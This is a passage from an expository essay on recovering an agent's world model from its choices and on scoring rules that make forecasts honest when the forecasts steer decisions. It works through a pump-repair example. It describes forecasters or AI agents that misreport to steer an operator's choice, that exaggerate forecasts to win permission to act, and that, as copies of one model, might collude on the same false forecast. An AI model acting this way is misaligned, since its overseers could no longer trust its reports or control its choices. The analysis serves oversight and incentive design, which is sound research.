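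Asking a given agent about deeper goals helped much less. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but was still 0.031 at depth 600. For those trained on only 500 steps, it was 0.171, 0.157 and 0.155 at the same depths. This is probably because the agents chose their actions using explicit models of the environment that they had learned, and those models contained mistakes. The procedure used only the agents' choices, and asking about deeper goals can recover an agent's model more precisely but can't correct the mistakes in it.

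The experiment therefore supports the claim that choices can reveal a model the agent has. It is weaker evidence about agents that were not built around a model, and for those the argument rests on the proof. The experiment's world also had only twenty states, which is very small compared with the software and machinery that current agents operate.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The bound is uninformative at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses optimally for every goal about the immediate result of its next action, its policy places no limit on any transition probability, so this isn't a weakness of their method.

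Suppose such an agent wants the leak to stop at the next step, and it closes valve A. An observer can conclude that no other action has a better chance of stopping the leak, but not how good that chance is. All three options might work 99% of the time, or 1% of the time, with the agent choosing arbitrarily. The same is true of its choices for every other immediate goal, because if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

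So to choose well, this agent needs at most a ranking of its actions for each target. It doesn't need to know how likely any of them is to succeed. Longer goals reveal these probabilities because they set an action's successes against its own failures, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts can then be used to measure how likely the action is to succeed.

Ordinary maintenance records look much more like one-step choices than like the theorem's questions. If the agent closes valve A at every leak, the log is evidence of how it ranks its options, and little else. An observer can learn more by offering the agent a reference device whose chance of stopping the leak is known. If the agent prefers valve A to a device that it knows works 60% of the time, it presumably gives valve A at least a 60% chance of stopping the leak. The theorem rules out getting a number from the policy alone.

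### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the full state of the environment. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, and most real agents see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes both restrictions, with some tradeoffs.

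For a randomised agent, the observer looks for the k at which "at most k" becomes the more probable choice. This requires either many repetitions of each question or access to the agent's action probabilities. The failure rate δ must also be below 1/2, because an agent that flipped a fair coin at every question would pick the better goal half the time, which is enough for δ = 1/2, and its answers would contain no information.

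The new bound, for m attempts, is

√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For valve A with δ = 0.04, this comes to about 0.17 with 25 attempts and 0.041 with 250, compared with 0.094 and 0.030 for a deterministic agent. An agent that randomises still has to learn about its environment, though somewhat less than a deterministic one.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. The author acknowledges that this seems odd, since it means an agent that can't tell a leaking pump from a dry one can still reveal how often valve A works. The result follows from how the proof sets up the goals. They refer to the true state of the environment, and the agent has unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it happens to have made the required attempts, perhaps without ever finding out whether it succeeded. Its only informed decision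 is the first one, about which goal is more likely.

If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, the result can fail. Suppose the agent's only instrument is a pressure gauge stuck at zero, and its goal is to see a reading of zero. It succeeds whatever the valves do, so it can be optimal without knowing anything about them. The same paper points out that a penalty for slowness might also make the result fail. The extension is therefore less reassuring for real agents, which developers normally train under time limits and on signals that someone or something can observe.

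### True probabilities and the agent's own

The theorem recovers the environment's true behaviour, within the bound, because it assumes that the agent is competent, and a competent agent's choices must depend on how the environment actually behaves. But an investigator usually wants to know what the agent predicted, and that prediction may be false.

The misinformed agent introduced at the start gives valve A only a 0.2 chance. With ten attempts, it switches at k = 2, where it picks a goal with a true probability of about 0.2% over one with a probability of 99.8%. That choice is far from competent, so the theorem doesn't apply. The switch at k = 2 is still good evidence that the agent believes the chance is close to 0.2.

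Richens and colleagues show that this reading is justified under a different assumption, that the agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own world model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same bound. This version can distinguish the two agents whose repair records matched for a thousand leaks. When asked about ten attempts with valve B, the agent that gives it no chance of success picks "at most 0" immediately, while the agent that gives it a 0.6 chance doesn't switch to "at most" until the number reaches 6.

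The choice of assumption matters because both give the same number, but for different things. An observer who sees a switch at 7 may conclude that valve A works about 70% of the time if the observer assumes the agent is competent, or that the agent believes this if the observer assumes its choices fit its own model. Neither assumption is easy to check. To measure δ, the observer needs the best achievable success rate, which for these goals depends on the probability being estimated. The observer can calculate that rate in a simulator with known rules, but must then assume that the agent is as competent outside it.

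Consistency with the agent's own model is easier to test, at least in part. The observer can estimate the same probability twice, once from counts of successes and once from unbroken runs. If the first method gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.3, the agent's choices can't all be based on a single probability.

The procedure can also underestimate what an agent has learned, because an agent with an accurate model may plan badly. Probing its activations might work better in that case. The opposite error is also possible, since a world model that an observer can compute from the agent's choices may not amount to knowledge. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but does not show that the agent uses that model to plan or support any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

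### Belief and desire

All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. In a working plant, the observer may have to infer both the agent's predictions and its goal from the same choices, and many combinations of the two can fit those choices.

The best-known positive result is the representation theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world it occurs in. Without that assumption, an observer can explain the same choices with different probabilities by adjusting the utilities to compensate.

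Suppose valve A stops leaks that start upstream of the pump and no others, while the engineer has a 0.5 chance of stopping a leak wherever it starts. Consider two agents:

| | Chance that the leak is upstream | Value of stopping an upstream leak | Value of stopping a downstream leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Agent 2 cares more about upstream leaks, perhaps because they flood the control room. Closing valve A is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to Agent 1, and calling the engineer is worth 0.5. Closing valve A is worth 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 to Agent 2, and calling the engineer is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5.

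The two agents agree about every possible repair, not just these two options, because both assign a value of 0.7x + 0.3y to any action that stops upstream leaks with probability x and downstream leaks with probability y. But Agent 1 thinks valve A will work 70% of the time, and Agent 2 thinks it will work half the time. An observer therefore can't tell which agent is in control from any record of its choices among repairs.

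Counting "stopped upstream leak" and "stopped downstream leak" as separate outcomes doesn't help the observer distinguish the agent's beliefs from its desires. That would require knowing the agent's preferences about impossible actions, such as one that stops an upstream leak when the leak is downstream.

Even a unique representation doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. Richens and colleagues note that one could fit a world model and a utility function to an agent that picks its actions purely at random. Savage's theorem also needs a ranking of all the available actions, but a policy shows only the agent's top choice.

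Their procedure avoids the confound by giving the agent its goal and scoring it only on the probability of reaching that goal. This works if the agent adopts the goal. Suppose training has made it prefer successful repairs, so that it values the "more than k" goal twice as much as the other. With ten attempts and a belief of 0.7, it switches at k = 8 instead of k = 7, and the observer overestimates its belief by 0.1. With 250 attempts, the same preference shifts the estimate by only about 0.01, because the odds change so quickly near the switch that doubling the value of one goal hardly moves it. Goals with many attempts therefore give some protection against mild preferences, but none against an agent that pursues a different goal or chooses so as to mislead the observer.

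### Predicting choices in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goal, and has established that the agent correctly predicts the effect of every available action, often still can't determine from this what the agent will do after its surroundings change.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision there match the true effects. For example, suppose a grounded medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It tracks a blood-pressure variable Z, which is 1 for 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients overall and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. A new group of patients also takes a second drug that sets Z to 1 for everyone. What will the AI prescribe for this group?

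The observer knows that among the 40% of patients whose Z is already 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half, but not what the agent expects for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything anyone has observed. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients after the change and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An agent with the first model keeps prescribing treatment 1, and an agent with the second switches to treatment 0.

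The observer can still work out limits on how much worse each treatment could be. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of the uncertain 60% recover with it and all of them recover with treatment 0. The success rates are then 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0, so treatment 1 may be worse by as much as 0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it is worse by 0.8. The observer can't rule out either treatment, because either could be the worse one.

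The observer could conclude more if the drug changed Z for fewer patients. Suppose Z was already 1 for 90% of patients, and the patients in that group who recover make up 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0. Even if the remaining 10% all failed to recover with treatment 1 and all recovered with treatment 0, the overall recovery rates would be 80% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0. Any grounded agent that maximizes recovery would then prescribe treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision in this way.

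Bellot and colleagues also derive results for an observer who knows less. The figures below are lower limits on the advantage the agent believes each treatment has. The observer can be certain that the agent will choose a treatment only if its figure is above 0. A figure of −1 means that the observer knows nothing.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
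| The agent's beliefs match the observed probabilities exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |

If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to real recovery, both figures drop to −1. The same happens if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier behaviour was.

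Some of an agent's beliefs can't be recovered from its behaviour, even when the environment stays the same. On one account, a decision is fair if the person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. An agent's beliefs about this are compatible with any behaviour, so an observer can't show from behaviour alone that the agent thought its decision unfair, or close to fair. Behaviour does partly constrain the agent's beliefs about harm, meaning how much better off someone would have been under another decision. These limits have some bearing on blame, but the blame score described earlier needs only the agent's probability of a bad outcome under each action, which grounding fixes in the original environment.

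### Changing the environment

If earlier behaviour can't show which model the medical agent has, the observer can put the agent in the new situation, perhaps with simulated patients, and see what it prescribes. If it switches to treatment 0, it doesn't have the first of the two models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, and that an observer can reconstruct that model from the way the agent adapts.

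A causal model specifies which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone intervened on part of the system. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly saying whether a pipe is leaking. The pump vibrates on half of all days. The pipe leaks on 90% of the days with vibration and 30% of the days without it. That is 60% of days overall, so with its sensors off, the agent should say "leak". These figures don't show whether vibration causes leaks or leaks cause vibration.

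Staff now fit a damper that stops all vibration, and they tell the agent. If vibration causes leaks, the chance of a leak falls to 30% and the agent should say "no leak". If leaks cause vibration, the chance stays at 60% and the agent should still say "leak". This single answer shows whether the agent believes that vibration causes leaks or that leaks cause vibration.

To get a number, the observer mixes interventions. The agent learns that staff will fit the damper with probability q and otherwise pierce the pipe, which makes a leak certain. It has to answer without knowing which they did. If vibration causes leaks, the chance of a leak is

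0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q,

which drops below one half when q passes 5/7, or about 0.71. An observer who sees the agent's answer change at that point can work backwards to the 0.3. The general proof uses the same idea, searching for mixtures at which the best decision changes and calculating the model from them. As in the either-or questions about valve A, the numbers come from the point where the agent changes its mind.

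Richens and Everitt prove that, for optimal agents, this method recovers the full causal structure and all the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's score, except in a negligible set of finely balanced cases. For slightly suboptimal agents, the error grows in proportion to how far they fall short, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to adapt with little loss. They checked the reconstruction on 1,000 small random environments, each with two hidden binary variables.

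Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The damper exposes that gap, which the either-or questions would never do. Changing the environment is therefore a stronger test than watching an agent's choices or offering it new goals, at least for finding out what the agent would expect after a change.

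The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosis or prediction. Closing a valve changes the state of the pump, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to that decision. The observer must also know what the agent is trying to achieve and how it responds to a very large set of interventions, many of which nobody would carry out on a working plant. A simulation makes these interventions practical if the agent treats it as it would the real plant.

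A failed test is also harder to interpret than a passed one. If the agent still says "leak" after staff fit the damper, it may believe that leaks cause vibration, but it may also have ignored the message about the damper or not understood what a damper does. The observer can check by telling it that staff have sealed the pipe. If it still says "leak", it isn't taking in the messages, so its answer about the damper is weak evidence about its causal beliefs.

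## Rewarding honest forecasts about actions that may never be taken

Asking the pump agent how likely each of its options is to stop the leak takes much less work than carefully building goals and altering environments. The agent then needs a reason to give its real probabilities, and an observer can provide one by rewarding forecasts according to how well they match what happens.

Rewarding honest forecasts by comparing them with outcomes works for events that the forecast doesn't influence. It works much less well when an operator uses the forecast to choose an action, because the actions not chosen have no outcomes to compare. Below, an honest forecast is one that matches the forecaster's own probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong.

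### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects no other report to score higher than its true probabilities, and strictly proper if it expects every other report to score lower. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out that a flat payment of $5 is proper, since lying gains nothing, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

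Some natural scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose the operator pays a forecaster p if the leak stops and 1 − p if it continues, where p is the reported chance that it stops. A forecaster that believes the chance is 0.7 expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, so it maximizes its expected payment by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, avoids this. The score is twice the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. If it believes the chance is q and reports p, its expected score is

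2[qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)] − p² − (1 − p)² = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and this penalty is zero when p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.82 if the leak stops and 0.02 if it continues, for an average of 0.58. A report of 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the average to 0.50.

The rest of the formula, q² + (1 − q)², depends on the event. It is 0.5 for a fair coin toss and 1 for a certain event. This makes no difference to a forecaster that can't affect the event. But any strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike gives higher scores, on average, for events that are easier to predict.

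### When the forecast guides the choice

Suppose the operator does whatever the forecaster recommends, then scores its forecast for that action with the Brier rule. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.58 from recommending valve A, 0.50 from recommending the engineer and 1 from recommending valve B, which is certain to fail, so it recommends valve B. Oesterheld and Conitzer generalize this in *Decision Scoring Rules*. If the best action leads to m equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast for it earns 1/m on average, while an honest forecast for an action that is sure to end badly earns 1.

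An operator would probably notice if the forecaster recommended closing a valve that it also said wouldn't work. But the forecaster can still mislead an operator who asks for a forecast about every option and takes the most promising one. It can report a chance of stopping the leak of 0 for valve A, 0 for the engineer and 0.01 for valve B. The operator closes B, the leak continues, and the forecaster scores 0.9998. Its lies about valve A and the engineer don't lower its score because neither option was tried, so the record shows only a nearly perfect forecast.

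*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example with higher stakes. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single figure, the forecaster scores best by saying exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care. If the unit asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, the forecaster scores best by saying 90% without extra care and a higher figure with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the 90% forecast matches the patients' actual risk.

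A decision rule turns forecasts into an action, or into a probability for each action. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm analysed the "max" rule, which takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, recount Othman and Sandholm's result that if the decision rule is deterministic, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly best. An operator might instead accept the best action and an honest forecast for that action alone. Othman and Sandholm showed that this is possible, but Hudson notes that no rule for a single forecaster can achieve it while treating all outcomes alike.

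Othman and Sandholm's own rule gives a score of 2p − p² if the chosen action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the reported probability of success. A forecaster that believes the probability is q has an expected score of 2qp − p². This is highest when it reports p = q, which gives an expected score of q². The expected score is now 0.49 for valve A, 0.25 for the engineer and 0 for valve B, so the forecaster has an incentive to get the operator to close valve A. To use this rule, the operator has to specify which outcome counts as success.

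### Trying every action occasionally

The observer may want an honest forecast for valve B. Chen and colleagues prove that a scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. (For a single forecaster, there can be exceptions for a negligible set of reports.) Suppose two forecasters agree about valve A and the engineer, but one gives valve B no chance and the other gives it a 0.6 chance. If the operator never closes B, each report has the same expected score for both forecasters. The same report is then best for both, even though their honest reports differ, so the scheme can't strictly reward both for honesty.

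If every action has some chance of being taken, the operator can make honesty strictly best by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the operator takes the most promising action with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. A Brier score for valve A is divided by 0.98, and a score for valve B by 0.01. On average, this division cancels out each action's chance of being taken, so an honest forecaster expects 0.58 + 1 + 0.50 = 2.08 whichever action the operator favours. The forecaster therefore can't gain by steering the choice. Reporting 0.6 for valve B would lower its expected score by 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

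Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked carry correspondingly more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The operator's chance of stopping the leak falls from 70% to 69.1%. This direct loss is small because closing valve B is merely useless. If closing it burst the main pipe, the operator would have to burst the pipe about once in every hundred leaks. Taking bad actions less often reduces the loss, but evidence about them then accumulates more slowly. At a probability of 0.01, there is a 37% chance that a hundred leaks will pass without anyone closing valve B. When someone does close it, the forecaster's score for that leak is multiplied by a hundred, so the forecaster's total score depends heavily on luck.

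Hudson adds two practical objections. People often can't commit to taking a terrible action if a random number generator selects it, and they may not know the exact probabilities of their choices, which the division requires. An observer with a training rig can avoid most of the harm by running the random trials there, but then has to assume that the agent's forecasts for the rig match its forecasts for the plant.

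### Paying the forecaster in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer study an operator who won't randomise and always follows the recommendation. They prove that a payment that rewards the best recommendation can also strictly reward the forecaster for honestly reporting the recommended action's expected utility, but nothing else about its outcome. Paying for accuracy about anything else would give the forecaster a reason to recommend actions whose outcomes are easy to predict.

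With only two outcomes this restriction is harmless, because if a stopped leak is worth 1 and a continuing one 0, the expected utility is the probability of success. With three outcomes, it loses some information. Suppose a slowed leak is worth 0.5, and a forecaster believes that closing valve A would stop the leak with probability 0.6, slow it with probability 0.2 and do nothing with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 0.7. It could instead report 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which also comes to 0.7. No valid payment rule would penalise it for this, so the operator can't rely on its reported probability that closing the valve would do nothing.

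The operator can still use an ordinary Brier score for facts that the choice doesn't affect, such as what the pressure gauge will read just before anyone acts.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every valid rule amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the result. In the simplest version, the operator gives the forecaster ten shares that each pay $1 if the leak stops. The forecaster expects $7 from valve A, $5 from the engineer and nothing from valve B, so it recommends valve A. The operator learns which option the forecaster thinks is best, but not how likely the forecaster thinks it is to work.

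Selling shares at rising prices reveals that too. Suppose the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1 for the hundredth. A forecaster that gives valve A a 0.7 chance values each share at 70 cents, so it buys 70 of them and stops. (It is indifferent about the last one.) For each recommendation, its best purchase is as follows:

| Recommendation | Shares bought | Total price | Expected payout | Expected profit |
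|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve A | 70 | $24.85 | $49.00 | $24.15 |
| Engineer | 50 | $12.75 | $25.00 | $12.25 |
| Valve B | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The forecaster recommends valve A, and the number of shares it buys shows its probability. Othman and Sandholm's rule works the same way, since a forecaster that reports p effectively receives 2p shares for a total price of p².

The prices have to be the same whichever action the forecaster recommends. If the operator gave the forecaster a hundred free shares whenever it recommended the engineer, it would expect to make $50 from them and would stop recommending valve A. The forecaster also mustn't be able to bet against the repair. If it could sell a hundred shares short at 50 cents each, it would recommend valve B and keep the $50.

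Share rules are cheap and favour good decisions, but an observer learns little from them about the options nobody takes. The sale of 70 shares implies that the forecaster gives neither the engineer nor valve B a chance above 0.7. The sale would look the same if the forecaster gave valve B a 0.6 chance.

### Competing forecasters

Hiring several forecasters doesn't remove the incentive to steer the decision. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which forecasters take turns revising a public set of forecasts, one for each possible action. Each forecaster earns the score of their forecast for the action taken minus the score of the previous forecast for that action, and the operator cancels all bets on the other actions.

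Chen and colleagues show how this can fail. The market gives a solar investment a 2/3 chance of profit and a wind investment a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If it corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because it didn't improve the wind forecast. If it also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for its correction.

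Hudson removes this incentive by having forecasters compete. Each earns its score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. Two honest forecasters score the same whatever happens, so neither gains from an action that is easy to predict.

The operator also needs a suitable decision rule. In Hudson's main version, the operator believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster reports 0 for valve A while the other honestly reports 0.7. The operator closes A, and the liar expects to lose 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 to its rival. If the liar instead reports 0.9 for valve B, the operator closes B and the liar loses 1.62. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the operator takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. He also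 proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum contest can achieve this.

Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, within limits. Suppose one forecaster reports 0 for the engineer, whose true chance is 0.5. Its rival could report 0.71 so that the operator calls the engineer. The rival's penalty would then be about 0.09 and the first forecaster's 0.50, so the rival would score better. This threat keeps reports about the engineer between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The threat doesn't work for valve B, which never works. To expose a false report of 0.6, the rival would have to report more than 0.7, which is a bigger error.

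Hudson offers two ways to elicit honest forecasts about more actions. The operator can deliberately take an action that the forecasters disagree about, which makes honesty about every action strictly best. But even slight noise in the forecasts would then make the operator's choice close to random. Alternatively, the operator can randomise among only the options it is willing to take, such as valve A and the engineer. This elicits honest forecasts for both without requiring anyone to close valve B, but the forecast for valve B remains unchecked.

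The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one forecaster knows the engineer's chance of success is 0.5 while its rival believes it is 0.2, and both are right about valve A. If both reported honestly, the operator would choose valve A and the two would tie. The better-informed forecaster can expect to beat its rival by reporting 0.71 for the engineer, because this error adds 0.09 to its expected penalty while the rival's error adds 0.18. The operator then calls the engineer, with a 0.5 chance of success, even though valve A had a 0.7 chance.

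The forecasters must also care only about their scores. These always add up to zero, so the forecasters can't gain as a group from the contest. But if they share another aim, such as keeping the engineer away, they could agree on the same false forecast and tie, which might be easy for two copies of one model.

Oesterheld has questioned whether the contest is needed. The operator could ask one forecaster to recommend an action and pay it in shares, then ask another to predict what that action will do and pay it by the Brier rule. The second forecaster can't influence the choice, so it has no reason to lie. The operator gets the best action and a full, honest forecast for it, and each forecaster's honesty doesn't depend on what the other knows.

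Hudson objects to basing rewards on results because the operator must specify how good each outcome is, which is often hard, and because some outcomes might affect the operator's ability to report that value. Oesterheld replies that the operator only has to judge the one outcome that occurred, whereas choosing between forecasts means comparing whole distributions of possible outcomes. In realistic cases these distributions are enormous, and a forecaster might search for actions whose forecasts merely appear attractive. He grants that the contest works for a wider range of preferences, including those of an operator who doesn't maximise expected utility. The split arrangement seems better for an operator who can recognise a stopped leak.

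### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared about the decision only because it affects the score. The pump agent may have a more direct interest, such as a reward for fixing leaks without the engineer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor's choice doesn't affect the weather, so she can check the forecast whichever venue she picks, but the forecaster still has a reason to lie.

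Suppose she rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.4, and the forecaster values the rental at 0.1 on the scale of the Brier score. If the forecaster believes the chance is 0.3, an honest report has an expected score of 0.58. Reporting 0.4 lowers the expected score to 0.56 but adds 0.1 for the rental, for a total of 0.66, so the forecaster exaggerates. It will do the same for any belief between about 0.18 and 0.4.

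Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for its stake in the decision. If the mayor pays it an extra 0.1 whenever she chooses the park, it no longer has a stake in which venue she picks, and only the Brier score influences its report. For this to work, she has to know the size of the stake. If it is really 0.13, an incentive of 0.03 remains, and the forecaster may still exaggerate by up to 0.12. Boutilier derives general limits on the size of the misreport and on the resulting loss to the decision maker. These limits are tighter if the score penalizes errors more sharply near the point where the decision changes.

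An operator who can't compensate the agent can allow for its exaggeration when setting the threshold for permission. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an AI agent that gets a strictly proper score for its forecast and also benefits if the forecast earns it permission to act. Suppose the pump agent wants permission to close valve A and values that permission at 0.08 Brier points. The operator would otherwise call the engineer, so it should grant permission only if the chance that closing the valve will work is above 0.5.

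If the operator sets the approval threshold at a reported 0.5, the agent will exaggerate to reach it whenever its belief is above 0.3, because 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The operator would then approve many plans that are worse than calling the engineer. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.7, the agent will exaggerate to reach it only if its belief is at least 0.5. The operator then approves exactly the right plans, even though some of the forecasts are exaggerated.

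Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, as long as permission isn't worth too much to the agent. Here the limit is 0.5 points. Above that, an agent with a belief of 0.5 would gain even by claiming certainty. They also show that, within this limit, any approval rule that is best for the operator gives some agents a reason to misreport.

This arrangement suits an operator better than an investigator, because an agent that reports exactly 0.7 could believe anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The operator could instead approve the plan with a probability equal to the reported figure. Every agent would then add 0.02 to its true belief (except near 1, where there is no room), and an investigator who knew this could subtract it. But the operator would sometimes approve hopeless plans. In both cases, somebody has to know how much the agent values permission relative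 to accuracy.

### Scores as training signals

A human expert can read the payment rule and work out which report pays best. With an AI model, developers use the score in training, adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The results above then describe what training pushes the model towards, even if the model has no goal of scoring well and no information about the score.

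Much of this still applies when the model learns from past events. Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule, a strictly proper rule. The model's outputs can't change past events, so training pushes it towards accurate probabilities. Current models can still be overconfident, because training doesn't guarantee that a model reaches the objective's optimum or that its accuracy extends to new tasks.

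Hudson lists several ways a model might still come to steer decisions. It may have learned to search for outputs that score well. Developers or market competition may favour models whose forecasts come true. A model trained only on history may also behave differently once people act on its forecasts.

He tested joint scoring on small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated operator with random preferences mostly chose whichever action the forecasts made look best, and training took into account how each forecast would change that choice. Without joint scoring, the networks' forecasts became very accurate for the actions the operator took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the operator's results levelled off early. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the operator's results kept improving.

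In one version, Hudson scored each network against an identical copy of itself. Another version used random disturbances within a single network to produce two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other. This second version was the best at correcting networks that had already learned to steer the operator's choice, and it corrected them faster than training that ignored the effect of forecasts on that choice.

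The experiment shows that the incentive can shape a network and that zero-sum scoring can counteract it. But Hudson built the incentive into the training calculation, which ordinary training on historical data doesn't do, so the result provides little evidence about how often large language models learn to steer. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) also uses simulations, in which agents learn from strictly proper decision scores in a task where the best action depends on the circumstances.

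Random trials also work differently in training. Chen and colleagues note that a paid forecaster has a reason to be honest as long as they believe the operator might take any action. But if the trials are so rare that nobody closes valve B during training, the model's forecasts for closing it are never scored, so training doesn't correct them.

An agent that chooses its own actions needs particular care, because it can pick the predictable option without persuading anyone. Developers could give the pump agent 1 point for stopping the leak and subtract the squared error of its forecast. Let y be 1 if the leak stops and 0 if it doesn't. Then

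y − (p − y)² = 2py − p²,

which is Othman and Sandholm's rule again. The agent does best by closing valve A and forecasting 0.7.

If developers care more about calibration and subtract four times the squared error, an honest agent's expected reward is 0.7 − 4 × 0.21 = −0.14 for valve A and −0.5 for the engineer. For valve B it is 0, so training now favours closing the useless valve and correctly predicting failure. With any weight above 1 on the squared error, an agent will prefer certain failure if its best option is unlikely enough to work.

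"Honest" also means something different for a trained model than for a paid forecaster. A paid forecaster already has a belief and decides whether to report it. Training can change both the model's belief and its report, or change only the part of the network that answers questions. A model might therefore learn to forecast accurately when asked while another part of it selects its actions, much as the model in the maze walked into walls it had correctly described. An observer can look for this by comparing the agent's stated forecasts with the either-or choices described earlier. If the agent reports 0.7 for valve A but its choices switch at a point that implies 0.3, its reports are not a reliable guide to the predictions behind its actions.

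## What a record of accurate forecasts proves

A good scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report what it believes. Often, though, an observer has only a record of forecasts and results. Economists and statisticians have proved that, for a very wide class of tests, an agent that knew nothing about the pump could have produced an equally good record. Their proofs rely on premises that don't always hold for an AI agent.

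### Calibration and what it misses

Suppose closing valve A stops 90% of leaks when the pump's seal is new and 50% when it is worn, and the seal is new in half of all leaks. One forecaster checks the seal and says 0.9 or 0.5. Another knows only the overall success rate and says 0.7 every time. Both are calibrated, meaning that events they give a probability of p happen about a fraction p of the time.

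Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure departures from this with the calibration score

C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p)/t,

where t is the total number of forecasts, n(p) is how many of them were p, and ρ(p) is the share of those after which the event happened. The sum runs over every value of p the forecaster used. For both forecasters at the pump, C approaches zero as leaks accumulate.

An event that happens every other day gives a starker comparison:

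| Forecasts | Calibration score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, always correct | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and so on | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about any given day. The third is slightly miscalibrated and far more useful.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which for yes-or-no events ranks forecasters by average squared error. This error is the sum of the calibration score and refinement, which depends on how well the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. At the pump, the forecaster who checks the seal has an average squared error of 0.17, and the other has 0.21.

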